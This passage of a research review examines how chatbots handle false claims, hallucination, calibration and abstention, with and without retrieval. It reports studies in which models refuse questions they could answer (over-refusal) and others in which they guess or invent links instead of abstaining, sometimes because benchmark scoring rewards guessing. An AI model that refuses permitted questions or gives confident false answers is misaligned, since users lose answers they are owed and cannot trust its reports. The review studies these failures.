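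Assuming every response repeated the claim, rejected it or declined to answer, correct rejections rose from 51% in 2024 to 65% in 2025, while false answers nearly doubled. The false share of attempted answers rose from 26% to 35%. The 2025 chatbots score higher than the 2024 ones only if λ is below about 0.8. Neither the headline figure of 35% nor a plain accuracy score shows that right and wrong answers both increased.

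A test from July 2026 gave better results. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote a neutral question about each story and another that assumed it was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots with web access answered all 30 questions. NPR counted a response as a debunking only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately and reached the right conclusion. Responses that did none of these were complete failures, and the rest were "muddled".

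The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR compared them with four search engines only on the worst outcome, which for a search engine meant that every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links. Google's summaries mostly debunked the stories, but Microsoft Bing's mostly didn't.

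Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links. The sample is also small, since the 30 questions cover only 15 stories. Still, search engines needed only one sound link to pass, which makes the chatbots' lead more impressive.

NPR's count of citations gives some indication of whether the failures came from the sources or from how the chatbots read them. The AI answers mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines listed them, so the chatbots probably did better because they read more critically, not because they found more reliable pages. But Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed than when it succeeded, so the sources probably mattered too. The test can't separate the two effects because the systems didn't all read the same pages.

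Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, ran a trial that comes closer to doing so. From February 2026, its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about claims they were checking, once just before publishing a fact check and again afterwards. The second time, the web contained a new, reliable correction. Full Fact lists 39 major errors over five months, 33 from before publication and 6 from after it. All the models that had accepted a fake photograph of a Ryanair cabin window corrected themselves. Five of the six later errors repeated earlier ones. In the sixth, Grok corrected a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani but then denied that he was the mayor of New York.

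An error that disappears after a fact check is published was probably caused by the lack of a good source, and in several cases the model cited the fact check. When an error persists, either the search missed the fact check or the model disregarded it, and the trial doesn't show which. Full Fact doesn't give the number of questions, so we can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. Many of them also involved recognising images or videos, which is a different skill from judging text. Google replied that the trial had used outdated models through a channel for developers, and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them.

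*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026) is the first report from Full Fact's AI trust benchmark. The charity asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff scored repeated answers to 22 of the questions for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. No model repeated the central falsehood on the sensitive civic questions, but some gave outdated figures as current, and several presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout it.

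Asking a model the same question every day can reveal an unstable answer that a single test would miss, but not why the answer changed. The search results may have changed, or the model may have produced a different answer from the same pages. Similarly, an outdated figure could come from an old page or from the model's weights.

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism had earlier tested whether AI search tools could identify the source of an excerpt. Columbia Journalism Review published the results in March 2025 as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The centre took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight tools, making 1,600 queries in all. The tools had to name the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They rarely declined when they couldn't answer accurately, and the paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than the free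 ones. Some invented links or cited copies of the article on other sites.

A Google search for each excerpt returned the original article in the first three results. But some of the publishers block AI companies' crawlers, so a tool that respected the block may not have been able to read the article. An invented link is easier to blame on the model, because a bad source can't explain it. The test measured attribution, not whether the tools could tell true claims from false ones.

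Poor attribution was still common later that year. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed four assistants' answers about the news. Popular Information reports serious sourcing problems in 31% of the responses, and in 72% of Gemini's. These problems make it harder for a reader to catch a false answer by checking the source.

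### What developers can repair

Ranking sources by reliability keeps some false pages out of the prompt. It works only if a better page exists, and in the first hours after an event there may be none. Research by Morgan Wack, a political scientist interviewed by NPR, found that AI tools gave more inaccurate information when doubtful sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Ranking also can't help when a page from a usually reliable source answers a different question or contains an error.

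Comparing sources can catch that last kind of error. In a method that Wu and colleagues attribute to Xiang and colleagues, the model answers from each document separately, and the system combines the answers. Suppose five pages each have a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong at most 6% of the time. Answering separately also prevents one false page from changing how the model reads the others. But if all five pages copied the same report, the risk stays at 20%. Propaganda networks publish the same story on many sites, so the system has to count independent origins instead of pages.

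A developer can also use the model's confidence to choose between its answer from memory and its answer from the passage. Wu and colleagues calculated the average token probability of each answer, ranked it against other answers of the same type, and kept the answer with the higher rank. This raised GPT-4o's score from 61.5% to 75.4% on a test where always copying the passage would score 50%. By the measure in the table above, GPT-4o replaced right answers with false ones about 21% of the time instead of 61%, but it also kept wrong answers about 17% of the time instead of 4%. The method helped on a test full of false passages, but it could reduce accuracy on a shop's own documents.

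Training on altered passages can teach a model to follow the text if the target answer is the altered fact, or to resist the text if the target is the original fact. A model trained only to resist might reject the shop's new returns period, because it can't tell an update from a falsehood. The training data therefore needs both kinds of example, with clues such as dates and publishers that distinguish them. This training can't help with a false claim about a new event if the passage contains no such clues and the model has nothing in its weights to compare the claim with.

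### Telling bad sources from bad reading

Chatbot companies could separate the two causes by saving every page the system retrieves for a question, then rerunning the question on the same model with one page changed. If replacing a false page with a true one corrects the answer, the error came from the source. If the answer stays wrong, the model read or weighed the pages badly. Repeating each question several times would show how much the answer varies by chance.

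Researchers could test how well a model weighs evidence by keeping a claim the same and changing only its source. A model that does this well should accept a drug dose more readily from a medicines regulator than from an anonymous forum. It should also be less likely to change its own answer when it is confident, provided that its confidence has reliably predicted accuracy on similar questions.

A test needs true passages that contradict the model's memory, including some about recent changes, because a model that ignored all retrieved text would get full marks if every passage were false. It also needs some questions on which memory and passage are both wrong and the model should abstain. The model's success rates in the two kinds of conflict, f and g, should be reported separately. A developer could then combine them with the share of false pages in a particular collection, which may be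 far lower than in any test.

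## Whether a model can know what it does not know without retrieval

A model needs some estimate of how reliable its memory is, both to weigh that memory against a retrieved passage and, when it has no passage, to choose between guessing and abstaining. The evidence suggests that a model's weights usually hold a rough signal of which facts they lack, but that models often answer anyway.

### Three signals of confidence

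The signal that takes the least compute is the probability the model gave to the tokens of its own answer. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, their geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. Taking a mean keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they have more tokens. But "4 July" and "July 4" split the probability between them, so each can score low even when the model gives that date a high probability overall.

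Disagreement among a model's repeated answers can show that it doesn't know something. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Semantic entropy, a common measure of this disagreement, groups the answers by meaning and computes −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group. Ten matching answers score 0, while a split of five, three and two scores 1.03. The method requires several answers per question, and it can't catch a false date that the model has learned well and repeats every time.

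Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence, but this works badly. In *Know2Guess*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine open models rate their confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. Qwen3.5-9B got 50% of its attempted answers right, and its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 48 points on average. If that gap was all overconfidence, its stated confidence averaged about 98%.

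Another option is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether an answer is right. *Inside-Out* found that answers can be ranked more accurately from internal states than from outputs.

To turn any of these signals into abstention, a developer sets a threshold and withholds answers that score below it. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is right on 36 of the 40 it is most confident about, 15 of the next 30, and 3 of the last 30:

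| Answers given | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54 | 46 | 0 | 46% |
| Top 70 | 51 | 19 | 30 | 27% |
| Top 40 | 36 | 4 | 60 | 10% |

Raising the confidence threshold for answering removes mostly wrong answers at first, then more and more right ones. The best threshold depends on the penalty for a wrong answer.

### Why a well-trained model still guesses

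Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining leads to wrong answers even if the training text contains no errors. Their proof compares writing a true statement with judging whether a given statement is true. Imagine an equal mix of true statements from the training text and random false ones. The model sorts them, and a statement counts as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. Then

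error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

|V| is the number of valid statements. δ compares the share of the model's own output that lies above the cut-off with the share of training text that does, so it is small when the model imitates its training text well.

If someone's birthday never appears in the training text, the model has no way to tell the true date from the other 364. It classifies statements about that birthday as true or false no better than chance, so its misclassification rate is about a half. Doubling that gives an error rate close to 1.

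Kalai and colleagues adapt a method from Alan Turing to estimate how many facts the training text leaves out. In a sample, the share of items that appear exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, about 20% of new birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the text never mentions, and the pretrained model should get at least that share wrong. The argument holds even if the model remembers every fact that appeared once, because those facts are used to estimate how many others are missing.

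The exact theorem is weaker than "at least 20%" because it also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, this term is about 12 percentage points, so the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8%, minus δ. With 100 million, the term is about 1.5 points. The theorem also assumes that facts are random and unrelated. That fits birthdays, but a person's name often gives a clue to their nationality, so a model can do better than chance on some facts it has never seen.

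A finished assistant can still avoid wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it had a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Its output would look nothing like ordinary text, so δ would be large and the inequality would allow an error rate of zero. Later training can move a model toward saying "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, but it can also make the model's probabilities less well calibrated. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

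### Do tests teach guessing?

Developers could use this later training to teach models to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage developers from doing so. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

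*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate on SimpleQA than GPT-5 mini, even though o4-mini is wrong more than three-quarters of the time and GPT-5 mini makes far fewer errors. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the prompt, which told both models when to guess, GPT-5 mini became more accurate than o4-mini.

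They also had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the answers were inconsistent. All four made fewer errors but also lost accuracy. A developer who chose between versions by accuracy alone would reject this change. The experiment shows how a metric can favour guessing, but it doesn't show that metrics caused the guessing in current models.

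Kirichenko and colleagues found more direct evidence by testing Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The last stage, which used reinforcement learning to reward answers that a program could verify as correct, made the model worse at abstaining.

Rewards can also teach a model to abstain, but developers can't easily control how often it does. TruthRL, a training method, gives a model 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a fixed reward for abstaining. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (2026). To maximize its expected score, a model should answer only when it is at least 25%, 50% or 75% sure, respectively. But in eight of nine combinations of model and question set, the share of questions answered varied by less than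 five percentage points across the three rewards.

Some leaderboards have begun to reward models for not guessing. Sebastian Raschka reports that version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, gives a 10% weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to the non-hallucination rate on that test (100% minus the hallucination rate). The other 85% comes from tests of other abilities. If a model is right on half of the AA-Omniscience questions, wrong on a quarter and abstains on the rest, guessing instead of abstaining would raise its combined score on average only if the guess had more than about a two-thirds chance of being right.

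### R-Tuning and its cost in right answers

R-Tuning, a method from 2023, teaches abstention through examples:

1. The developer asks the model questions whose answers are known.
2. The developer finds the questions the model gets wrong and replaces their target answers with a refusal.
3. The model trains on the mixture, learning to answer the questions it got right and refuse the others.

Ordinary fine-tuning would train the model to give the correct answer to every question, including those it got wrong. Gekhman and colleagues suspect that such training teaches a model to answer without any basis. R-Tuning avoids this, but its labels can be wrong. It labels a lucky guess as known and a fact the model has stored but fails to recall as unknown. The second error may teach the model to refuse questions it could have answered with more thinking. The labels also go out of date when the developer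 trains the model further.

Zhang and colleagues tested R-Tuning without retrieval on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights and three sets of factual questions. On TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B with R-Tuning answered 74% of the questions and got 12.5% of those answers wrong, so it was right on 65% of all questions and wrong on 9%. Without R-Tuning, the same model answered only the 92% of questions on which its repeated answers agreed most, and was right on 79% of all questions and wrong on 13%. R-Tuning avoided about four wrong answers per 100 questions but gave 14 fewer right ones, which is better only if a wrong answer does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a right one does good.

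Training a model on new facts can have the opposite effect. Pletenev and colleagues (2025) found that refusals could disappear when they stored new facts in a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. A developer who adds facts this way should check how often the model refuses as well as how accurate it is, because a model that no longer refuses may be guessing more.

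### Abstention without abstention training

Error rates alone can't show which method abstains better, because a model can lower its error rate by answering fewer questions. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared methods at equal answer rates, by setting a threshold so that another model answered as many questions as an abstention-trained model did.

When a model must answer a fixed share of questions, a method can reduce errors only by making the answers more accurate or by choosing better which ones to withhold. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and has to withhold 30 answers. If 24 of the withheld answers are wrong, 16 errors remain among the other 70, or 23%. If training also corrects five of the remaining errors, the rate falls to 16%, although the model is no better at choosing which answers to withhold.

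By this measure, TruthRL abstained no better than a simple threshold on the original model's semantic entropy. On average, 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined to answer were ones the original model had got wrong, compared with 84.6% for the threshold. TruthRL made fewer errors because it had also learned to answer more accurately.

Zhang and colleagues then trained models only for accuracy, with 1 point for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including abstention. They used a threshold to withhold doubtful answers afterwards. These are the average shares of attempted answers that were wrong, with TruthRL's abstention reward set to 0:

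| | At R-Tuning's answer rates | At TruthRL's answer rates |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention-trained model | 29.0% | 26.9% |
| Original model, threshold on agreement | 23.6% | 31.3% |
| Accuracy-trained model, threshold on agreement | 22.8% | 27.4% |
| Accuracy-trained model, threshold on a probe | 20.9% | 26.0% |

R-Tuning did worse than a threshold on the original model in all nine combinations of model and question set. The best alternative to TruthRL scored less than a point higher than it, so the alternative's main advantage is that a developer can change the threshold at any time. Changing how often a TruthRL model abstains requires retraining, which may have little effect.

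Training for accuracy raised it by 2.4 to 5.9 points but often weakened the signals from the model's outputs, especially in Llama. The probe held up better because Zhang and colleagues retrained it on each new model. A model rewarded only for answering can evidently still carry the information needed for abstaining, provided that something outside the model reads it. A probe requires access to the model's internal state and answers already marked right or wrong, so users of a commercial chatbot can't add one themselves.

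### Reasoning and unanswerable questions

Training a model to reason can make it less likely to abstain when a question has no answer. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with AbstentionBench, which contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, along with answerable ones. Two models with further training for reasoning abstained on 24% fewer of the unanswerable questions, on average, than the models they came from. Giving them more tokens to reason with made their answers to reasoning problems more accurate but generally made abstention worse. Model size made almost no difference to abstention in a comparison of Llama models with 8 to 405 billion weights.

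The result on reasoning comes from only two models, both well behind current ones. Many of the questions also lack a detail needed to answer them, so they test whether a model notices the omission more than whether it knows the limits of its memory. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written system prompt made models abstain more, which suggests that some failures come from the models' default behavior.

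In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that reasoning models detect when a problem is unanswerable. They gave five models maths problems made unanswerable, for example by deleting a key number. The models often invented the missing detail or reasoned in circles until they ran out of tokens. But when the researchers interrupted the circular reasoning and asked for an answer, the models correctly abstained in more than half of cases. By the end of the reasoning, probes on most of the models distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems with over 80% accuracy.

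Interrupting a model many times gives it many chances to abstain, so the behavioural result probably overstates what the models recognised. Liu and colleagues' remedy, which monitored a probe during the reasoning and steered the model towards abstention when the probe indicated a flawed problem, provides better evidence. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, abstention on unanswerable problems rose from 17% to 61%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell only from 62% to 61%. Accuracy would have fallen further if the method had simply made the model more likely to abstain on every problem.

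### Invented names and real gaps

Know2Guess mixes real questions with ones that have no supported answer, such as who painted a mural in a town that doesn't exist. The models could answer, abstain or refuse on policy grounds. These are the results for four of them on the test's 867 real and 213 unanswerable questions:

| | Real: right | Real: wrong | Real: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
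| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 58% | under 1% | 11% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 44% | 52% | 4% | 94% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 46% | 6% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34% | 30% | 36% | 100% |

Llama and Mistral had similar accuracy, but Mistral abstained on eight times as many unanswerable questions. Some of this difference came from the prompt. With a shorter version of the instructions, Llama abstained on 73% of the unanswerable questions, and its accuracy on the answerable ones fell by only four points.

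Mistral's 94% overstates its self-knowledge, because it got 453 real questions wrong and abstained on only 31. It could evidently recognise a made-up subject but seldom recognised that it didn't know a real fact. The wording of the unanswerable questions may also have made them easy to spot. Meng and colleagues found that a simple classifier using only words and letter patterns ranked an unanswerable question above a real one about 98% of the time.

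Meng and colleagues assess Qwen3-8B unfairly by describing every abstention on a real question as unnecessary. Abstaining is sensible when the model would otherwise answer wrongly, and the test doesn't show how often that was the case. With a penalty of λ = 1, Qwen3-8B scores higher on the real questions than the other three models, including Qwen3.5-9B, which Meng and colleagues rank first overall.

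GPT-5 shows the same contrast between invented subjects and real gaps in its knowledge. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species names and allowed "NA" as a response. GPT-5 rejected 97.5% of the names, the much smaller GPT-5 nano rejected 99.5%, and the worst model rejected 8%.

AA-Omniscience tests models on facts in fields such as law, health and software, with a prompt to answer only if they are confident. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5 answered 39% of the 6,000 questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, or about 49% of the whole test.

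Jackson and colleagues set λ to 1 in the test's main score, so the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Partly right answers earn nothing. GPT-5 scored about −10. When the test appeared in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, with 36% right and about 31% wrong. It got slightly fewer questions right than GPT-5 but guessed much less often.

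Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with 13 points. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes this mainly to higher accuracy, and the reported figures imply that the model still answered about 40% of the questions incorrectly. In a later edition, before the test moved to version 1.1, different models still led on accuracy and hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy at 57%, while Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate at 17%.

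### The ceiling on abstention

Even a perfect filter could only remove wrong answers. If a model can answer 40% of questions correctly from memory, it would still get 40% right with the filter, and the other 60% would become abstentions. Real filters do worse because they also withhold some right answers. Changing a filter's threshold can't supply facts missing from the weights, though more thinking can help a model recall facts stored there.

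For questions about recent events, this limit matters more than the choice of abstention method. In Pathirage and Srijomkwan's test, perfect abstention would have eliminated GPT-5 mini's wrong answers, but the model would still have answered 36.5% of the news questions correctly. With search, it got 82.5% right and 3.5% wrong, which is a better score unless the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 13 times the credit for a right one.

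## Whether retrieval makes models abstain too little or too much

Retrieved text can change both how often a model abstains and how often it is right. Three studies seem to contradict each other on abstention. In the first, models abstained less when given passages, and often answered wrongly when the passages were insufficient. In the second, search made models more likely to answer questions that have no answer. In the third, useless passages made models refuse questions they could have answered from their weights.

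### Sufficient and insufficient context

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) try to separate errors caused by poor passages from errors in reading good ones. They define retrieved text as sufficient context for a question if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the text. For the question of which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

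The definition doesn't refer to the correct answer, so a live system can use it before anyone knows that answer. For the same reason, a page that gives the wrong returns deadline still counts as sufficient.

Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro one worked example, then had it label the retrieved text in each case as sufficient or insufficient to answer the question. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. With so few cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 87% and 96%. Simply checking whether the text contained the correct answer's wording matched the human labels on 81%.

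They then used this classifier on 1,452 questions from three sets. On FreshQA, where they took the text from web pages chosen to support the answers, 77% of the questions had sufficient context. On MuSiQue and HotpotQA, whose questions often need several facts, fewer than half did.

With retrieved text, GPT-4o's abstention rate fell from 34.4% to 31.2%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text to read makes a model more confident.

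These drops in abstention are weaker evidence of overconfidence than they seem. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, where most questions had enough text to answer them, so a model that abstained on every question from memory should abstain on far fewer when given the text. Claude's figure is hard to interpret because its reported accuracy and a 52% abstention rate would add up to more than 100% on each of the three question sets.

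The 115 hand-labelled cases give a clearer picture, though a small one:

| | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: wrong | Sufficient: abstained | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: wrong | Insufficient: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 14.3% | 1.6% | 9.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 12.7% | 4.8% | 23.1% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 3.2% | 11.1% | 9.6% | 36.5% | 53.8% |

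All three models abstained far more often on questions where the text was insufficient, but they still gave wrong answers to between 15% and 40% of those questions.

On the three larger sets, models correctly answered 35–62% of the questions with insufficient context according to the paper's summary, or 33–61% for the three models above according to its detailed results. Joren and colleagues think most of these answers were already in the models' weights. Some questions were easy to guess because they had only two possible answers. For others, the model combined part of the answer from the text with what it had memorized. For example, one question asked which sitcom role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* had played, and the text named the film's actresses but not their roles.

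A system that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would lose every correct answer the model gives in those cases. Joren and colleagues therefore combine the sufficiency label with the model's confidence to decide whether to answer.

Retrieval can also reduce both abstentions and wrong answers. Mistral 7B, the smallest model in the study, abstained on 29.8% of the MuSiQue questions from memory and on 11.8% with retrieved text. Its right answers rose from 6.6% to 28.8%, and its wrong ones fell from 63.6% to 59.4%. On HotpotQA, retrieval cut its wrong answers from 60.4% to 44.2% but raised its abstention rate from 7.6% to 9.2%.

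### Searching for answers that don't exist

All of those questions had answers. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions are about things nobody knows, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others rest on a false premise (how many eggs tigers lay) or leave out a necessary detail (the capital of Georgia, which could be the country or the American state). The researchers matched the unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar length and subject.

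Xie and colleagues tested nine models on each question with and without a search tool that returned Wikipedia passages. They report that search raised answer accuracy (the share of answerable questions a model got right) by 24.0% and lowered abstention accuracy (the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained) by 12.8%. These are relative changes; the averages they print give a rise of 13.3 percentage points and a fall of 7.0.

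The printed average for abstention accuracy without search is 54.7%, but the nine models' scores average 53.6%. Much of the drop with search comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose accuracy fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. No other model's accuracy fell by more than six points.

| Average | Answer accuracy, no search | Answer accuracy, search | Abstention accuracy, no search | Abstention accuracy, search |
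|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 55.5% | 68.8% | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| Recalculated | 55.5% | 68.8% | 53.6% | 47.7% |
| Recalculated without Hermes3-3B | 58.0% | 70.7% | 52.7% | 50.2% |

With Hermes3-3B excluded, search still raised answer accuracy by almost 13 points but lowered abstention accuracy by only about 2.5 points. For the other eight models, search barely changed abstention accuracy on questions about the unknown and lowered it by about four points on each of the other two kinds of question.

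A difference of 2.5 points is also small compared with the uncertainty in the grading. GPT-4o mini judged whether each response was an abstention, and a person who checked 100 responses disagreed with it on 16. Under its grading instructions, a response did not count as an abstention if the model expressed doubt but kept searching, so only models with search could lose credit under this rule. One of the paper's example errors is also debatable. When asked where the star of Bethlehem is, GPT-4o mini with search mentioned the silver star in the Church of the Nativity, which is a reasonable reply.

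Other examples are clear failures. Without search, Llama 3.2 3B responded to "Who was playing when the shooting started?" by asking which shooting the user meant. After one search, it described the killing of the guitarist Dimebag Darrell at a nightclub in Ohio. Kimi K2 correctly explained from memory that nobody has located Atlantis, but with search it gave coordinates in Mauritania.

### More searches, worse pages and better prompts

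Xie and colleagues also varied how many searches OpenAI's o4-mini could make. Its answer accuracy rose sharply with the first search and peaked at about seven searches. Abstention accuracy fell from 52.3% with no search to 46.3% with a limit of 19. The average of the two accuracies stopped improving after a limit of three, but the number of tokens used per correct response kept rising, from about 700 with no search to more than 9,000 with a limit of 19.

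Earlier questions in a conversation can also affect abstention. GPT-4o mini became less likely to abstain on an unanswerable question after a series of answerable ones, while its abstention accuracy stayed stable or rose slightly after a series of unanswerable ones.

For six of the models, the researchers changed the text the search tool covered:

| Source | Answer accuracy | Abstention accuracy |
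|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 2025 | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| Wikipedia, 2018 | 71.1% | 47.9% |
| Miscellaneous web text without Wikipedia | 70.1% | 50.1% |
| Live web search | 72.3% | 46.5% |

The same six models averaged about 52% abstention accuracy without search. Live web search, which commercial assistants use, lowered that average by about six percentage points. Models searched much more with the miscellaneous web text, but abstained about as well as with the current Wikipedia. Xie and colleagues suggest that consistently poor results may help a model recognise that a question has no answer.

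Whether models abstained appeared to depend much more on the content of the retrieved documents than on the source. Xie and colleagues had a model label documents as negative if they gave a reason to abstain, for instance by explaining that something is unknown, and as positive otherwise. Models abstained on 16–20% of the unanswerable questions when a search returned only positive documents, and on 89–99% when it returned only negative ones.

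The caption of the table with these results misleadingly describes the second number in each pair as the share of questions in that group. Those numbers run from 0 to 100 and add up to about 200% for each model, so they must be the average share of negative documents. The first number is the accuracy, as labelled.

This comparison can't show that negative documents cause abstention, because the documents came from different questions. A question about an obviously unsolved problem may be easier to recognise as unanswerable whatever the search finds. The "positive" group is also too broad, since under the labelling instructions it would include irrelevant pages as well as misleading ones.

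To test remedies, Xie and colleagues changed the prompt or added documents to the collection. These are the averages for the same six models:

| | Answer accuracy | Abstention accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search with the usual prompt | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| Prompt warns that the question may be unanswerable | 69.9% | 60.2% |
| Prompt also gives worked examples | 69.6% | 63.4% |
| Model first judges whether the question is answerable | 69.9% | 61.5% |
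| Ten documents per question explaining why information is missing | 70.9% | 53.8% |

Each change to the prompt raised abstention accuracy by at least ten points and lowered answer accuracy by less than two. The added documents helped less, perhaps because the search tool ranked them too low or returned them alongside many others. All three prompts more than offset the effect of search. We don't know how the models would have done with the same prompts and no search, so we can't tell whether search would still have made them abstain less.

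### Refusing questions the model could answer

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, studied the opposite error, over-refusal. They measure it as the share of questions the model can answer from memory but refuses anyway. They sort cases into four knowledge states by whether the model can answer from memory and whether the retrieved passages contain the answer. The model should refuse only when neither is true.

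To measure a model's knowledge, the researchers asked it each question repeatedly without passages and graded each fact as highly known, maybe known, weakly known or unknown. They counted questions in the first two grades as ones the model should answer. They then asked the questions again with different mixtures of useful and irrelevant passages.

The calibration results here are Brier scores, for which lower is better, and exclude refusals. A model's confidence was the share of 16 sampled answers that matched its most common answer. On English questions, a Llama model scored 0.127 with no passages, 0.192 with ten irrelevant ones and 0.026 with one useful passage among nine irrelevant ones. Its score barely changed, to 0.028, when the useful passage was among 19 irrelevant ones. A single useful passage therefore made confidence a much better guide to accuracy, even among many irrelevant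 passages.

On Chinese questions, irrelevant passages changed a Qwen model's calibration score little, from 0.250 to 0.261, but changed its refusals a great deal. The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, calculated from the published rates. The last column covers only the questions that the untrained model knew.

| | Right | Wrong | Refused | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passages, no further training | 40% | 57% | 3% | 0% |
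| Ten irrelevant passages, no further training | 11% | 53% | 36% | 36% |
| Ten irrelevant passages, R-Tuning | 8% | 20% | 72% | 68% |
| Ten irrelevant passages, in-context fine-tuning on irrelevant passages | 33% | 24% | 42% | 27% |
| Ten irrelevant passages, in-context fine-tuning on useful passages | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% |

Irrelevant passages made the untrained model refuse 33 more questions in every 100. It gave 29 fewer right answers but only four fewer wrong ones, so the extra refusals prevented few errors. It refused questions at almost the same rate whether it could answer them (about 36%) or not (37%).

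R-Tuning, which trains a model to refuse questions it previously got wrong, nearly doubled over-refusal. Its training prompts contain no passages, so the model learns to refuse when its confidence is low but doesn't learn to ignore irrelevant text. Irrelevant passages then lower its confidence on questions it could otherwise answer correctly, and it refuses those too. Zhou and colleagues measured how often a model still answers such questions correctly when given irrelevant passages. R-Tuning scored 14%, compared with 19% for the model without this training.

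In-context fine-tuning puts passages in the training prompts. In one version, every passage was irrelevant, and the target was the correct answer if the model could answer from memory and "I don't know" otherwise. This trained the model to fall back on its memory when the passages were useless, and its score on the same measure rose to 63%. With ten irrelevant passages, it abstained on 27% of the questions it could answer from memory and 58% of those it couldn't.

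This version did worse than the untrained model when retrieval worked. With one useful passage among ten, 78.7% of its responses were either right answers or justified refusals, down from 86.3% without the training. The model had learned to refuse questions it couldn't answer from its weights, and sometimes refused even when the answer was in the prompt.

The version trained on useful passages always had the correct answer as its target. It never refused, so its over-refusal rate was zero, but it got 60% of the questions wrong when all the passages were irrelevant. Over-refusal therefore has to be read together with the error rate. The mix of training targets also affects abstention. When Joren and colleagues trained Mistral on retrieved text with "I don't know" as the target for a fifth of the examples, its abstention rate on MuSiQue fell from about 12% to 1–2%, presumably because the other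 four-fifths taught it to answer.

Zhou and colleagues also compared a model's confidence with and without passages to detect when it should rely on memory. Using this method with the version trained on irrelevant passages reduced over-refusal to 17.6%, compared with 46.2% for a plain confidence threshold.

### Does the type of passage explain the disagreement?

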